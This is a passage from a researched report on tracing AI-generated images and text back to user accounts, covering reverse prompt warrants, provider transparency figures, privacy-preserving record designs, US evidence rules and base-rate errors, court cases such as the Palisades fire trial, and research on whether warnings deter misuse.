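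If a hundred accounts match and only one requested the picture, each has a 1% chance of being the source, which is hard to call a fair probability. If two match, the chance is 50%. A judge could limit the intrusion by approving the search in stages. The service would first report only how many accounts matched, and the police would have to return to the judge before learning any names. The *Chatrie* warrant had stages, but no judge reviewed the list between them.

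Some courts may reject broad searches even with such safeguards. EFF notes that in 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment categorically prohibits geofence warrants. If a court ruled similarly on searches of prompts, looking up an identifier might still be allowed, because the service wouldn't have to search other customers' records.

### Civil cases

The councillor could also sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the provider for the account holder's name. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it would generally prevent the provider from giving the conversation itself to a private party. The councillor would then have to demand the conversation from the user.

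Courts can order users to hand over their own chats. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a New York federal court ordered Bradley Heppner, the defendant in a criminal securities fraud case, to produce defence notes he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that police often find the conversations on a person's phone, so they don't have to ask the provider for them.

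When someone sues the provider, conversations of users who are not involved in the case can become evidence. In the copyright case against OpenAI, The New York Times first wanted 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder. In November 2025, however, the company published *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*, which objected to handing over 20 million. The court's order to remove identifying details gives the people who wrote those chats some protection, but they were not accused of anything and had no say in whether their chats were handed over.

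### Telling the user

OpenAI notifies users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency or a compromised account. If a court imposes a gag order, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. Anthropic has a similar policy and encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible.

Advance notice gives people a chance to challenge a demand in court. Under a gag order, only the provider can challenge the demand, and Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would. After a reverse search, a provider may notify the customers whose data it discloses, but those whose records it searched without finding a match will probably never know about the search.

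### An Irish comparison

The rules also depend on where the user lives. OpenAI serves customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Under OpenAI's policy, Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge to obtain any user data, even a name, except in an emergency. American police can get an American account holder's name with a subpoena.

The extra protection can slow an investigation. If the councillor and the account holder both live in Germany, German police normally have to go through Irish legal channels, although OpenAI Ireland may in some cases respond to them directly. By the time a judge approves the order, the user may have deleted the chat and the provider's copy may be gone. OpenAI Ireland will preserve records on request, but the policy sets a fixed preservation period only for the American company.

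### How often governments ask

OpenAI reports every six months on the government requests it receives. The table combines its reports for early 2024, late 2024 and late 2025 with the latest figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The table has no figures for the first half of 2025.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
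| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose more than twentyfold in two years, from 37 to 794. That is still only about one request for every million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025. Both companies report national security demands separately, and only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 249 for OpenAI in late 2025.

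In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests, and one of the ten emergency requests it received.

In late 2025, 62 successful requests to OpenAI for content covered 84 accounts. If each covered at least one account, no single request can have covered more than 23. Broad reverse prompt warrants that exposed the chats of hundreds of users therefore don't seem to have succeeded at OpenAI in that period. For non-content requests, the same calculation gives a maximum of 162 accounts. The figures don't show how many requests started with a prompt or a picture.

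Far more information reaches the authorities without a request. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material reports, about 160 times the number of government requests. The reports may include information about the user, and the centre passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same person, so the number of users reported is lower. OpenAI also says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

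### Dissidents and whistleblowers

A record that can identify a blackmailer can also identify someone who made a satirical picture of a president. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant that listed prompts about protests, abortion or a person's immigration status. EFF raises similar concerns, but neither Pfefferkorn nor EFF cites a case in which a prompt search exposed a dissident.

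The best evidence that such searches could spread comes from location data. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The *Chatrie* majority pointed out that police could use the same technique to learn who had attended a political rally.

Whistleblowers are particularly at risk from text searches. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to proofread an anonymous letter to a newspaper about corruption. If the newspaper prints the letter, an investigator could give the text to the provider and ask which account contains it, much as the agents in Maine did with the poem. The official may not realise that asking for proofreading created a record of who wrote the letter.

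Supporters of traceability can reply that a judge must approve a warrant, and that victims have privacy rights too. A woman whose face appears in a fake intimate picture may have no remedy unless somebody can identify its maker. India's rules provide for victims to learn who the user was.

Review by a judge offers less protection where criticizing the government is a crime, because a valid order could expose a satirist. OpenAI says it discloses data only in response to legal process consistent with international human rights principles. That policy gives it grounds to refuse such an order, but a dissident has to trust the company to do so.

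### People who read the chats

Providers look at some conversations without a warrant. OpenAI uses software to find chats that may involve dangerous behaviour, and its staff can review them. TechSpot reports that the company may contact the police if reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Even a very accurate filter will expose many innocent people at this scale. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week and the software wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000, staff would read 8,000 harmless conversations every week. These are not OpenAI's figures, and the real error rate could be higher or lower.

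Supporters of reviewing customers' chats can argue that it sometimes prevents violence, which tracing content afterwards can't do. Tracing doesn't require this review. A provider can look up a request identifier without anyone reading other customers' chats, and may need to view only one stored picture to check for a forged mark.

### Self-censorship

EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would hesitate to ask chatbots about subjects such as an abusive relationship. This is plausible, but EFF offers no measurements. Pfefferkorn says downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the US Department of Defense over issues including mass surveillance. That suggests some people choose a provider partly for privacy reasons, but it doesn't show that anybody stopped asking sensitive questions.

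ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, five months after OpenAI told users that a court had stopped it from deleting their chats. Defenders of logging can cite this as evidence that logging doesn't drive people away, but the number of users doesn't measure what they chose not to ask.

### Breaches and leaks

A thief could also steal any stored record. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that chat logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords. The 19 billion redactions in the first version of its 20-million-chat sample average 950 per chat. If a typical chat had 5,000 words, that would be about one redaction for every five words, so the software probably also removed much harmless text. Even if only one redaction in a hundred hid something private, the average chat would contain nine or ten private details.

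A provider could reply that it needs most of these records anyway, because customers want to see their old chats. Tracing adds to the danger when it leads a provider to keep records it would otherwise delete, or to create new ones. Even a table of request identifiers with no prompts in it is sensitive, because a thief who stole it and could also read the identifiers in pictures could find the account behind any marked picture posted anonymously.

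### Designs that expose less

A provider can reduce these risks without giving up on tracing altogether.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifiers instead of user numbers | Outsiders can't link a customer's pictures to one another | Nothing while the table exists; no account once the entry is gone |
| Short retention | Old requests are safe from warrants and thieves | Late requests fail |
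| Split keys | No single employee, thief or agency can look up a user | Delay, and a second organisation that may refuse |
| Detection tools that never reveal a user | People can check a picture without identifying anyone | The tool gives no lead to an account |

Short retention involves a compromise that a simple model makes clearer. Suppose requests from investigators arrive at random times after a picture is made, 90 days later on average. If the provider keeps the link to the account for T days, the share of requests that arrive in time is

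1 − e^(−T/90)

| Link kept for | Requests that arrive in time | Amount of data stored, compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 1 |
| 90 days | 63% | 3 times |
| 180 days | 86% | 6 times |
| 365 days | 98% | 12 times |

Keeping records for 90 days instead of 30 preserves the data needed to answer another 35% of requests. Extending the limit from 180 days to 365 covers only 12% more, but exposes twice as much data to thieves and broad warrants. Real delays will differ from those assumed here, and blackmailers who know the limit can wait for it to pass.

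Splitting a key works differently, because the provider can keep the record but can't read it alone. The provider encrypts the account number beside each request identifier, and then divides the decryption key between several organisations. In a common method, any two of three can recover the key. Let the key be the number s. The provider picks a random number r and gives organisation x the share

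f(x) = s + r·x

If s is 7 and r is 5, the three shares are 12, 17 and 22. The first two organisations can see that the shares rise by 5, so they subtract 5 from 12 to get the key, 7. An organisation with only the share 12 can't tell whether the key is 7, 2 or something else. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

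The provider might hold one share of the key, a court the second, and an independent privacy body the third. The police would bring a warrant for one identifier, and two of the three organisations would cooperate to unlock that entry. To prevent the first lookup from decrypting the whole table, each entry needs its own key, or the organisations need a way to decrypt one entry without reassembling the main key.

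This protects stored records from later misuse. It can't stop a dishonest provider from copying the account number before encrypting it. It also achieves little if the same company keeps every chat in an ordinary searchable history, because the police could search that instead.

Detection tools that never identify the user may be enough for many people. The councillor first needs to show that the picture is fake, and a public tool that reports only whether the service made it can do that. California restricts what such tools may disclose about users. The company running the tool should not record who checked which file, since a journalist might use the tool to check leaked material.

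In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI could make a similar change. If a chatbot company kept conversations only on its customers' devices, it would have nothing to search in response to a reverse prompt warrant. Investigators would also lose the main way of tracing an unmarked text to an account, and could recover the conversation only by finding the right device.

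## What a match proves in court

Suppose the watermark, the provider log and the login records all point to one customer as the source of the councillor's picture. That may be enough for the image service to close the account but too little to convict anybody.

### How much proof each decision needs

| Decision | Standard in the United States | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Whatever the terms of service allow | The account broke the rules, whoever was using it |
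| Search warrant | Probable cause | The search will probably turn up evidence of a crime |
| Civil damages | More likely than not | The defendant did it, and the law gives the victim a claim |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Every element of the crime, usually including what the defendant knew or intended |

Lawyers call the civil standard a *preponderance of the evidence*. Some claims, including fraud in many states, need "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the civil and criminal standards. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt.

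A conviction also requires proof of more facts than a ban does. Asking for a picture is often legal, so a prosecutor may have to show that the requester also published it or used it to demand money. Identifying the right person doesn't guarantee a conviction, as Steve Kramer's acquittal over the Biden robocalls showed.

A judge has to admit this evidence before a jury can weigh it. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern that decision in federal courts, and most states have similar rules.

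### Showing that the records are genuine

Under Rule 901, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this as a low standard. A witness who downloaded the councillor's picture could meet it for that picture. An engineer could meet it for a provider log by describing the logging system and showing that it produces accurate results.

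Rule 902 often allows a written certificate to replace a live witness. The rule covers regular business records, the output of an electronic process, and copies of data that an expert has checked, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must get notice and a chance to object.

A certificate shows only that the record came from the provider's system. According to the official note to the rule on electronic processes, a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". A certificate also can't show who was typing. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected prosecutors' argument that Facebook's certificate was enough to authenticate a set of chats, because Facebook could vouch for the accounts and times but not for the authors. The court still upheld the conviction because people who had chatted with Browne testified and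 Browne had admitted facts that tied him to the account.

### The log as a business record

Courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that somebody offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records that meet these conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The company kept it as part of its regular activity, and made such records routinely.
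- A witness or certificate confirms this.
- The other side has not shown that the source or method makes the record untrustworthy.

Hearsay rules treat the parts of a provider log differently. The server records the time, network address and account number automatically. These entries usually qualify for the business records exception, and many courts say they aren't hearsay at all because no person made a statement. The exception doesn't cover the account name unless the company checked it, because the customer typed it and had no business duty to tell the truth. The prompt is usually admissible against the defendant as their own words, but only if the prosecutor can show that the defendant wrote it.

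A report that an engineer writes for the police is not a routine record. Criminal defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, and Furman explains that in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court applied this right to forensic experts who tell the jury about another analyst's findings. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it, though most seem to think the expert may not. The defence therefore has a good objection if one engineer decodes the councillor's picture and a colleague testifies about the result.

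### Watermark decoding as expert evidence

A jury can read a log entry, with some help, but it can't judge whether 61 matching bits out of 64 identify a customer. That takes an expert, and Rule 702 requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the expert's testimony

- will help the jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies them reliably to the case.

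In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested assessing a method by whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance.

Watermark decoding would do well on some of these and badly on others. Researchers have published and tested many designs, but the error rates they report are for their own systems and may not apply to a commercial decoder that nobody outside the company has examined. The rates also may not apply to the picture in the case if it is a phone photograph of a screen or has been through an AI editor that the tests didn't include.

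There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a match. An examiner who relaxed the threshold after seeing the defendant's result could turn a failure into a match. The service should fix the threshold in advance and let a defence expert run the decoder on other pictures.

Signed metadata should be easier to defend, because the defence can repeat the check itself with the public key.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

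A prosecutor might try to avoid Rule 702 by calling the technician who ran the decoder instead of an expert. The technician can testify that the screen showed a certain customer number but can't explain why anyone should believe it. Furman says it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when no expert testifies. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to the machine's output in such cases.

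The committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The public then had six months to comment. Opinions differed on whether there was a problem to solve. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was already reaching courts without one, especially in criminal cases. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, wrote that the existing rules allow this.

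On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft, which would now ordinarily require an expert and accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists matters for the judge to consider. Several would be useful in a tracing case:

- whether tests of the system resembled the circumstances of the case
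- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it.

The draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to cover a neural network that decodes watermarks, but probably not a program that looks up a request identifier in a table.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never take effect. The revised version would need another round of public comment and could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee arranged to hear from technology experts in October, but by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

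The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. It would matter if prosecutors charged the councillor with bribery and offered the picture as a genuine photograph. The councillor would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the picture. The prosecutors would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The councillor could offer a watermark as evidence, but a corrupt councillor could add a forged one to a real photograph. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because the problem has rarely come up. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

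### How many of the named accounts are innocent?

An expert who testifies about a match will probably quote the chance that an unmarked picture would match some customer by accident. In the earlier example of 64-bit codes, that chance was up to 0.045% or 2.8%, depending on the threshold. The chance that the named customer is innocent is a different number, because it also depends on what share of the pictures people submit came from the service.

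Suppose investigators submit a million items, and the service generated 10% of them. The service traces 95% of those to the right account and names no account for the other 5%.

- Correct names: 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000
- Wrong names at 0.045%: 900,000 × 0.00045 = 405
- Wrong names at 2.8%: 900,000 × 0.028 = 25,200

At the lower rate, 405 of the 95,405 accounts named are innocent, or about 0.4%. At the higher rate, 25,200 of the 120,200 accounts named are innocent, or about 21%.

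In general, if b is the share of items that come from the service, t is the share of those that it traces correctly, and f is the chance that an unmarked item matches somebody, then

innocent share = (1 − b)f / [bt + (1 − b)f]

The table keeps t at 95% and changes the share of items that come from the service.

| Items from the service | Innocent accounts, f = 0.045% | Innocent accounts, f = 2.8% |
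|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 97% |

A prosecutor who told the jury that a 2.8% false match rate meant a 97.2% chance of guilt would commit the *prosecutor's fallacy*. If 10% of items come from the service, the chance that a matched item came from the account is 79%. That might satisfy the civil standard on this one point, but it leaves far too much doubt for a criminal conviction.

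The first row shows how much other evidence helps. If investigators submit only pictures whose signed metadata or known history already points to the service, they exclude most of the unmarked pictures before those can match anyone. A platform that runs every upload through the decoder is much closer to the bottom row.

### What the quoted chance leaves out

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in DNA evidence. A laboratory may report that only one unrelated person in a billion would share the profile found at a crime scene. That figure accounts for coincidence, but not for a mix-up in the laboratory or an innocent reason for the DNA to be there.

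In 2011 English police charged Adam Scott with a rape in Manchester after a laboratory reused a plastic tray that contained traces of his DNA. The quoted chance of a coincidental match was about one in a billion, and he spent months in custody. In California in 2012, investigators found Lukis Anderson's DNA on the fingernails of a murder victim, although Anderson had been in hospital that night. The same paramedics had treated Anderson and the victim.

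If r is the chance of a coincidence and e is the chance of any other error, then for small values

chance of a wrong match ≈ r + e

If the chance of a coincidental match, r, is one in a billion and the laboratory mixes up one sample in 10,000, the overall chance of a false match is still about one in 10,000. Making r smaller would improve the figure the jury hears but hardly change the risk of a false match.

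The same applies to a watermark. A clerk who attaches the wrong file to a trace request can produce a perfect match to an uninvolved customer, much as the reused tray did. A forged watermark is more like Anderson's DNA, a real trace that somebody carried to the wrong place. When a thief uses a stolen account, the match is correct but the account holder is innocent. In the example above, if thieves had used 1% of the 95,000 correctly named accounts, 950 more of the people named would be innocent, more than twice the 405 named by accidental matches at the lower rate.

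Running the decoder on unmarked pictures measures the chance of a random match, but not any of these risks. A service could estimate its clerical error rate by sending test cases through the whole procedure. Forgery has no fixed rate, because it depends on whether somebody wanted to frame this customer. An expert who quotes the chance of a random match should say that it excludes these other explanations, and the prosecutor should address them separately, using the stored picture, the login records and the defendant's devices.

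### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Post Office prosecutions in England show what can happen when courts trust a company's records too readily. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

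In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and legislation in 2024 quashed most of the rest.

The law of evidence had made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts again presumed that the computer worked unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce such evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon data several times before her trial. She was pregnant when she was imprisoned for a theft that had not happened, in 2010.

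A customer who denies requesting a picture could be in much the same position as the Post Office's sub-postmasters. The provider holds the log, the list of known bugs, and the record of which employees could change entries. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems, which made their complaints sound like excuses. A watermark decoder could cause a similar injustice if it kept matching plain white pages to one customer and each court heard about only one match. Defendants therefore need the provider's records of earlier errors and complaints as well as the log entry that identifies them.

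American rules are better than English ones on this point, because the party offering a record has to produce some evidence about the system behind it. But the company that runs the system can supply that evidence in its own certificate, and a defendant who wants to challenge it still needs the company's internal records. English criminal courts assess experts with questions much like those in *Daubert*, and a jury must be "sure" of guilt, but neither safeguard helps much if nobody tells the court about the system's faults. In January 2025 the British government asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly.

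Canada's evidence statute also presumes that an electronic system is reliable, though one common way to invoke that presumption requires some evidence that the computer was working properly. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council updated its guidance to judges on AI tools and deepfakes.

### What has linked defendants to AI content so far

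Investigators had little need to trace anything in the case of James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent. Strahler harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and sent videos of one victim to her co-workers. Some victims went to the local police, who later passed the case to the FBI. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

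Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to that offence, to cyberstalking, and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. On September 8 a judge sentenced him to 15 years, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices, and he had admitted to police that he sent the material to one of the women. Neither account of the case mentions a provider log or a watermark. The Act punishes people who knowingly publish such images or threaten to, so prosecutors had to connect him to the messages and posts rather than to an account at an AI service.

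In other cases, who made the image may matter more. Cole also describes an August 2026 appeals court ruling that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such images. Files on a computer may prove possession, but to prove production, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant generated them.

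Prompts can also be evidence of what someone was thinking. Jonathan Rinderknecht stood trial in Los Angeles in June 2026, accused of lighting a brush fire on New Year's Day 2025. Prosecutors say it smouldered underground for a week and then became the Palisades Fire. Months before the fire, he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a city in flames, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). The judge let jurors see the prompts but not the pictures, after the defence called the pictures "very, very prejudicial", according to a NewsTimes article of the same title (2026).

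When it charged Rinderknecht, the Justice Department said that a ChatGPT picture of a burning city had come from his digital devices. Prosecutors also relied on his phone's location data, security footage and witnesses. The defence blamed fireworks for the fire (Fox News, *Palisades arson trial begins*, 2026). The jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence (TechSpot, 2026), and the judge declared a mistrial (AInauten, *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial*). Even a perfect trace from the picture to Rinderknecht would not have shown who lit the fire.

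Police relied more on ordinary internet records in a Maryland case. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. It had been sent from an email account that police connected to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, through records that included a recovery phone number. They also found that he had used the school's network to look for AI tools. In 2025 he accepted a conviction for disrupting the school, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail.

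The clearest example of investigators using an AI provider's own records is the Maine case, now known as *United States v. Hoehner*, though the agents didn't need OpenAI's data to identify the suspect. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" like the one in that case, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

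In civil cases the link is sometimes obvious because a party submits the artifact to the court. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after the plaintiffs submitted a fake video of a witness. The judge noticed the witness's flat voice and repeated expressions, and found that the file's metadata contradicted the plaintiffs' story. Microsoft's suit over stolen API keys relies more on provider records.

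No court is publicly known to have relied on a user-level watermark to identify anyone. A sealed case could be an exception, and when a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors may never have to reveal how they found that person. But no major service is publicly known to give each customer a different mark, so courts have had little such evidence to consider. The first prosecutor to offer it would have to persuade a judge that the method is reliable without an earlier ruling to cite.

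## Does the prospect of being traced change behaviour?

Only a few of the people who misuse AI services will end up in court. Tracing could prevent far more harm if people who know about it decide not to make the content.

### The calculation behind deterrence

Economists and criminologists often treat the decision to offend as a bet. A person holds back when

p × c > g

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance of a sanction, c is what the sanction would cost them, and g is what they expect to gain. Suppose a fake picture of the councillor is worth $500 to somebody, and exposure would cost them $100,000 in lost earnings and reputation. They hold back if they think the chance of exposure is above 0.5%.

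In this formula, doubling the chance has the same effect as doubling the cost. Real offenders seem to respond much more to the chance. Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of arrest deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, offending hardly changed when people turned 18 and faced the heavier penalties of the adult courts. California's "three strikes" law threatened some offenders with 25 years or more in prison, but their arrest rate was only about 20% lower than that of similar offenders who didn't face the threat. By contrast, the prospect of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines when jail was almost certain to follow non-payment.

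Nagin's explanation is partly that an arrest does damage whatever the sentence, because friends and family disapprove and the person may lose their job or standing. We can add this to the model by splitting the sanction into stages:

expected cost = a × (L + k × S)

where a is the chance of arrest, L is the cost of the arrest itself, k is the chance of conviction after an arrest, and S is the cost of the sentence. With invented values of 1%, $50,000, 50% and $60,000, the expected cost is $800. Doubling the sentence raises it to $1,100, while doubling the chance of arrest raises it to $1,600.

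The best argument for tracing as a deterrent is that it affects how likely people think they are to be caught, which multiplies the effect of every other factor. The gains may still be modest. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) agrees that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, but reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

### Marks that nobody knows about

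Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be traced, so a hidden watermark deters nobody who doesn't know about it. If a service secretly raised the chance of identifying a requester from 1% to 50%, its users would behave as before. Investigators would catch more of them, but this could deter people only once news of the arrests spread.

A notice saying "we can trace this picture to your account" might deter misuse even if the service deletes its logs after a week, at least until enough people get away with it. The notice would also alert careful users, who might then remove the identifying mark or use another service.

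### Warnings at the moment of the search

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access “Barely Legal” Pornography* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether warnings deter people from visiting a site for such pornography, which served as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. The researchers put a fake advert for the site on a men's fitness website and randomly assigned the 419 people who clicked on it to one of five conditions. Of the 100 people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of the 81 who saw a message about police monitoring.

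The share fell by 23 percentage points, though the groups were small and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 37 points. The monitoring message resembles a notice that a service can trace its outputs. But a message about criminal law also cut the share to 50%, so the effect may have come from being reminded that the material could be illegal rather than from fear of being identified.

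In a second experiment, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. This is closer to the misuse of image generators, because the visitor would be supplying a picture of somebody else. The advertisement was clicked by 528 people. Among those who saw no warning, 60% tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38% of those who also saw a cartoon of a man being arrested for it. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

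CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades crime prevention programmes, rates such messages "Effective". But the experiments counted clicks on an "enter" button, so they couldn't show whether people who turned back went on to look for the same thing elsewhere.

Results from large websites are harder to interpret. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Pornhub in which 82% of people who received a warning did not search for child sexual abuse material again in the same session, though some of them would presumably have stopped anyway. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, studied a new warning that Google introduced in February 2025. They compared about 700,000 search sessions in nine countries that switched from Google's old warning to the new one with about 370,000 in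 five countries that had no warning before or after. The new warning reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points relative to the old one, not relative to having no warning. It also stressed consequences and offered confidential help, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fear of getting caught.

### The same warnings where nobody expects to be traced

Warnings might work less well on Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of nine messages on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites. ("CSAM" means child sexual abuse material.) Over 140 days in 2025, people made almost 20 million searches, about 3.1 million of which triggered a warning because they contained a banned term. In the second half of that period, the researchers changed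 the message from day to day. One version warned of arrest and the loss of job, relationships and freedom, another described the harm to children, and a neutral one only named a self-help programme.

No message changed the share of searches that contained banned terms. The share of people who clicked on a link to help rose from 8.7% to 15.7% after the redesign, so people did read the warnings. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that threats to trace somebody are less credible on Tor, which fits the view that deterrence depends on perceived certainty.

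Other explanations are possible. Banned searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 58% between 2017 and 2024, so the people who were easiest to deter may have left. Every banned search triggered some kind of warning, which left no unwarned group for comparison. Ahmia doesn't track individuals, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a particular person stopped.

Surveys and interviews give conflicting evidence on whether warnings change behaviour. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report from the Finnish charity Protect Children, includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for child sexual abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it, so the figure may include people who reflected but did not stop. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, an interview study of offenders,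 most participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one carried on. Because the study interviewed offenders, it would miss people whom a warning had stopped.

### Intruders who left sooner

Deterrence can make people offend less, or more carefully, without making them stop. Criminologists call this *restrictive deterrence*. Maimon, Sobesto and Cukier (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for hackers to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another, and showed some of the intruders a warning banner. The banner shortened their visits, but it did not make them leave immediately or reduce the number of break-ins. It shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection. The model would predict this if hackers find those machines more useful, because a larger gain takes a larger threat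 to outweigh it.

A user who learns that an image service can trace its pictures might respond in a similar way, either by making three pictures instead of thirty, which reduces harm, or by opening a separate account for them, which mainly makes the investigator's job harder.

### Real names in South Korea

In 2007, South Korea introduced something close to universal tracing by requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. Users could still appear under a nickname, but the site's operator knew who they were, much as an AI provider with verified accounts would know who was behind a request identifier.

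Malicious comments fell only from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to the country's communications regulator. A before-and-after comparison can't establish how much of that small fall was due to the rule. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

The result may not apply to serious crimes. The rule made people who post insults easier to identify, but most of them could still expect no punishment. Someone who makes blackmail material has more to fear from being identified.

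### Deepfake forums after a new law

The Take It Down Act, under which James Strahler was later convicted, gave researchers a chance to see how people respond to a new penalty. The US House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025. About a week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened next on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and on two pornography sites they call Website A and Website B.

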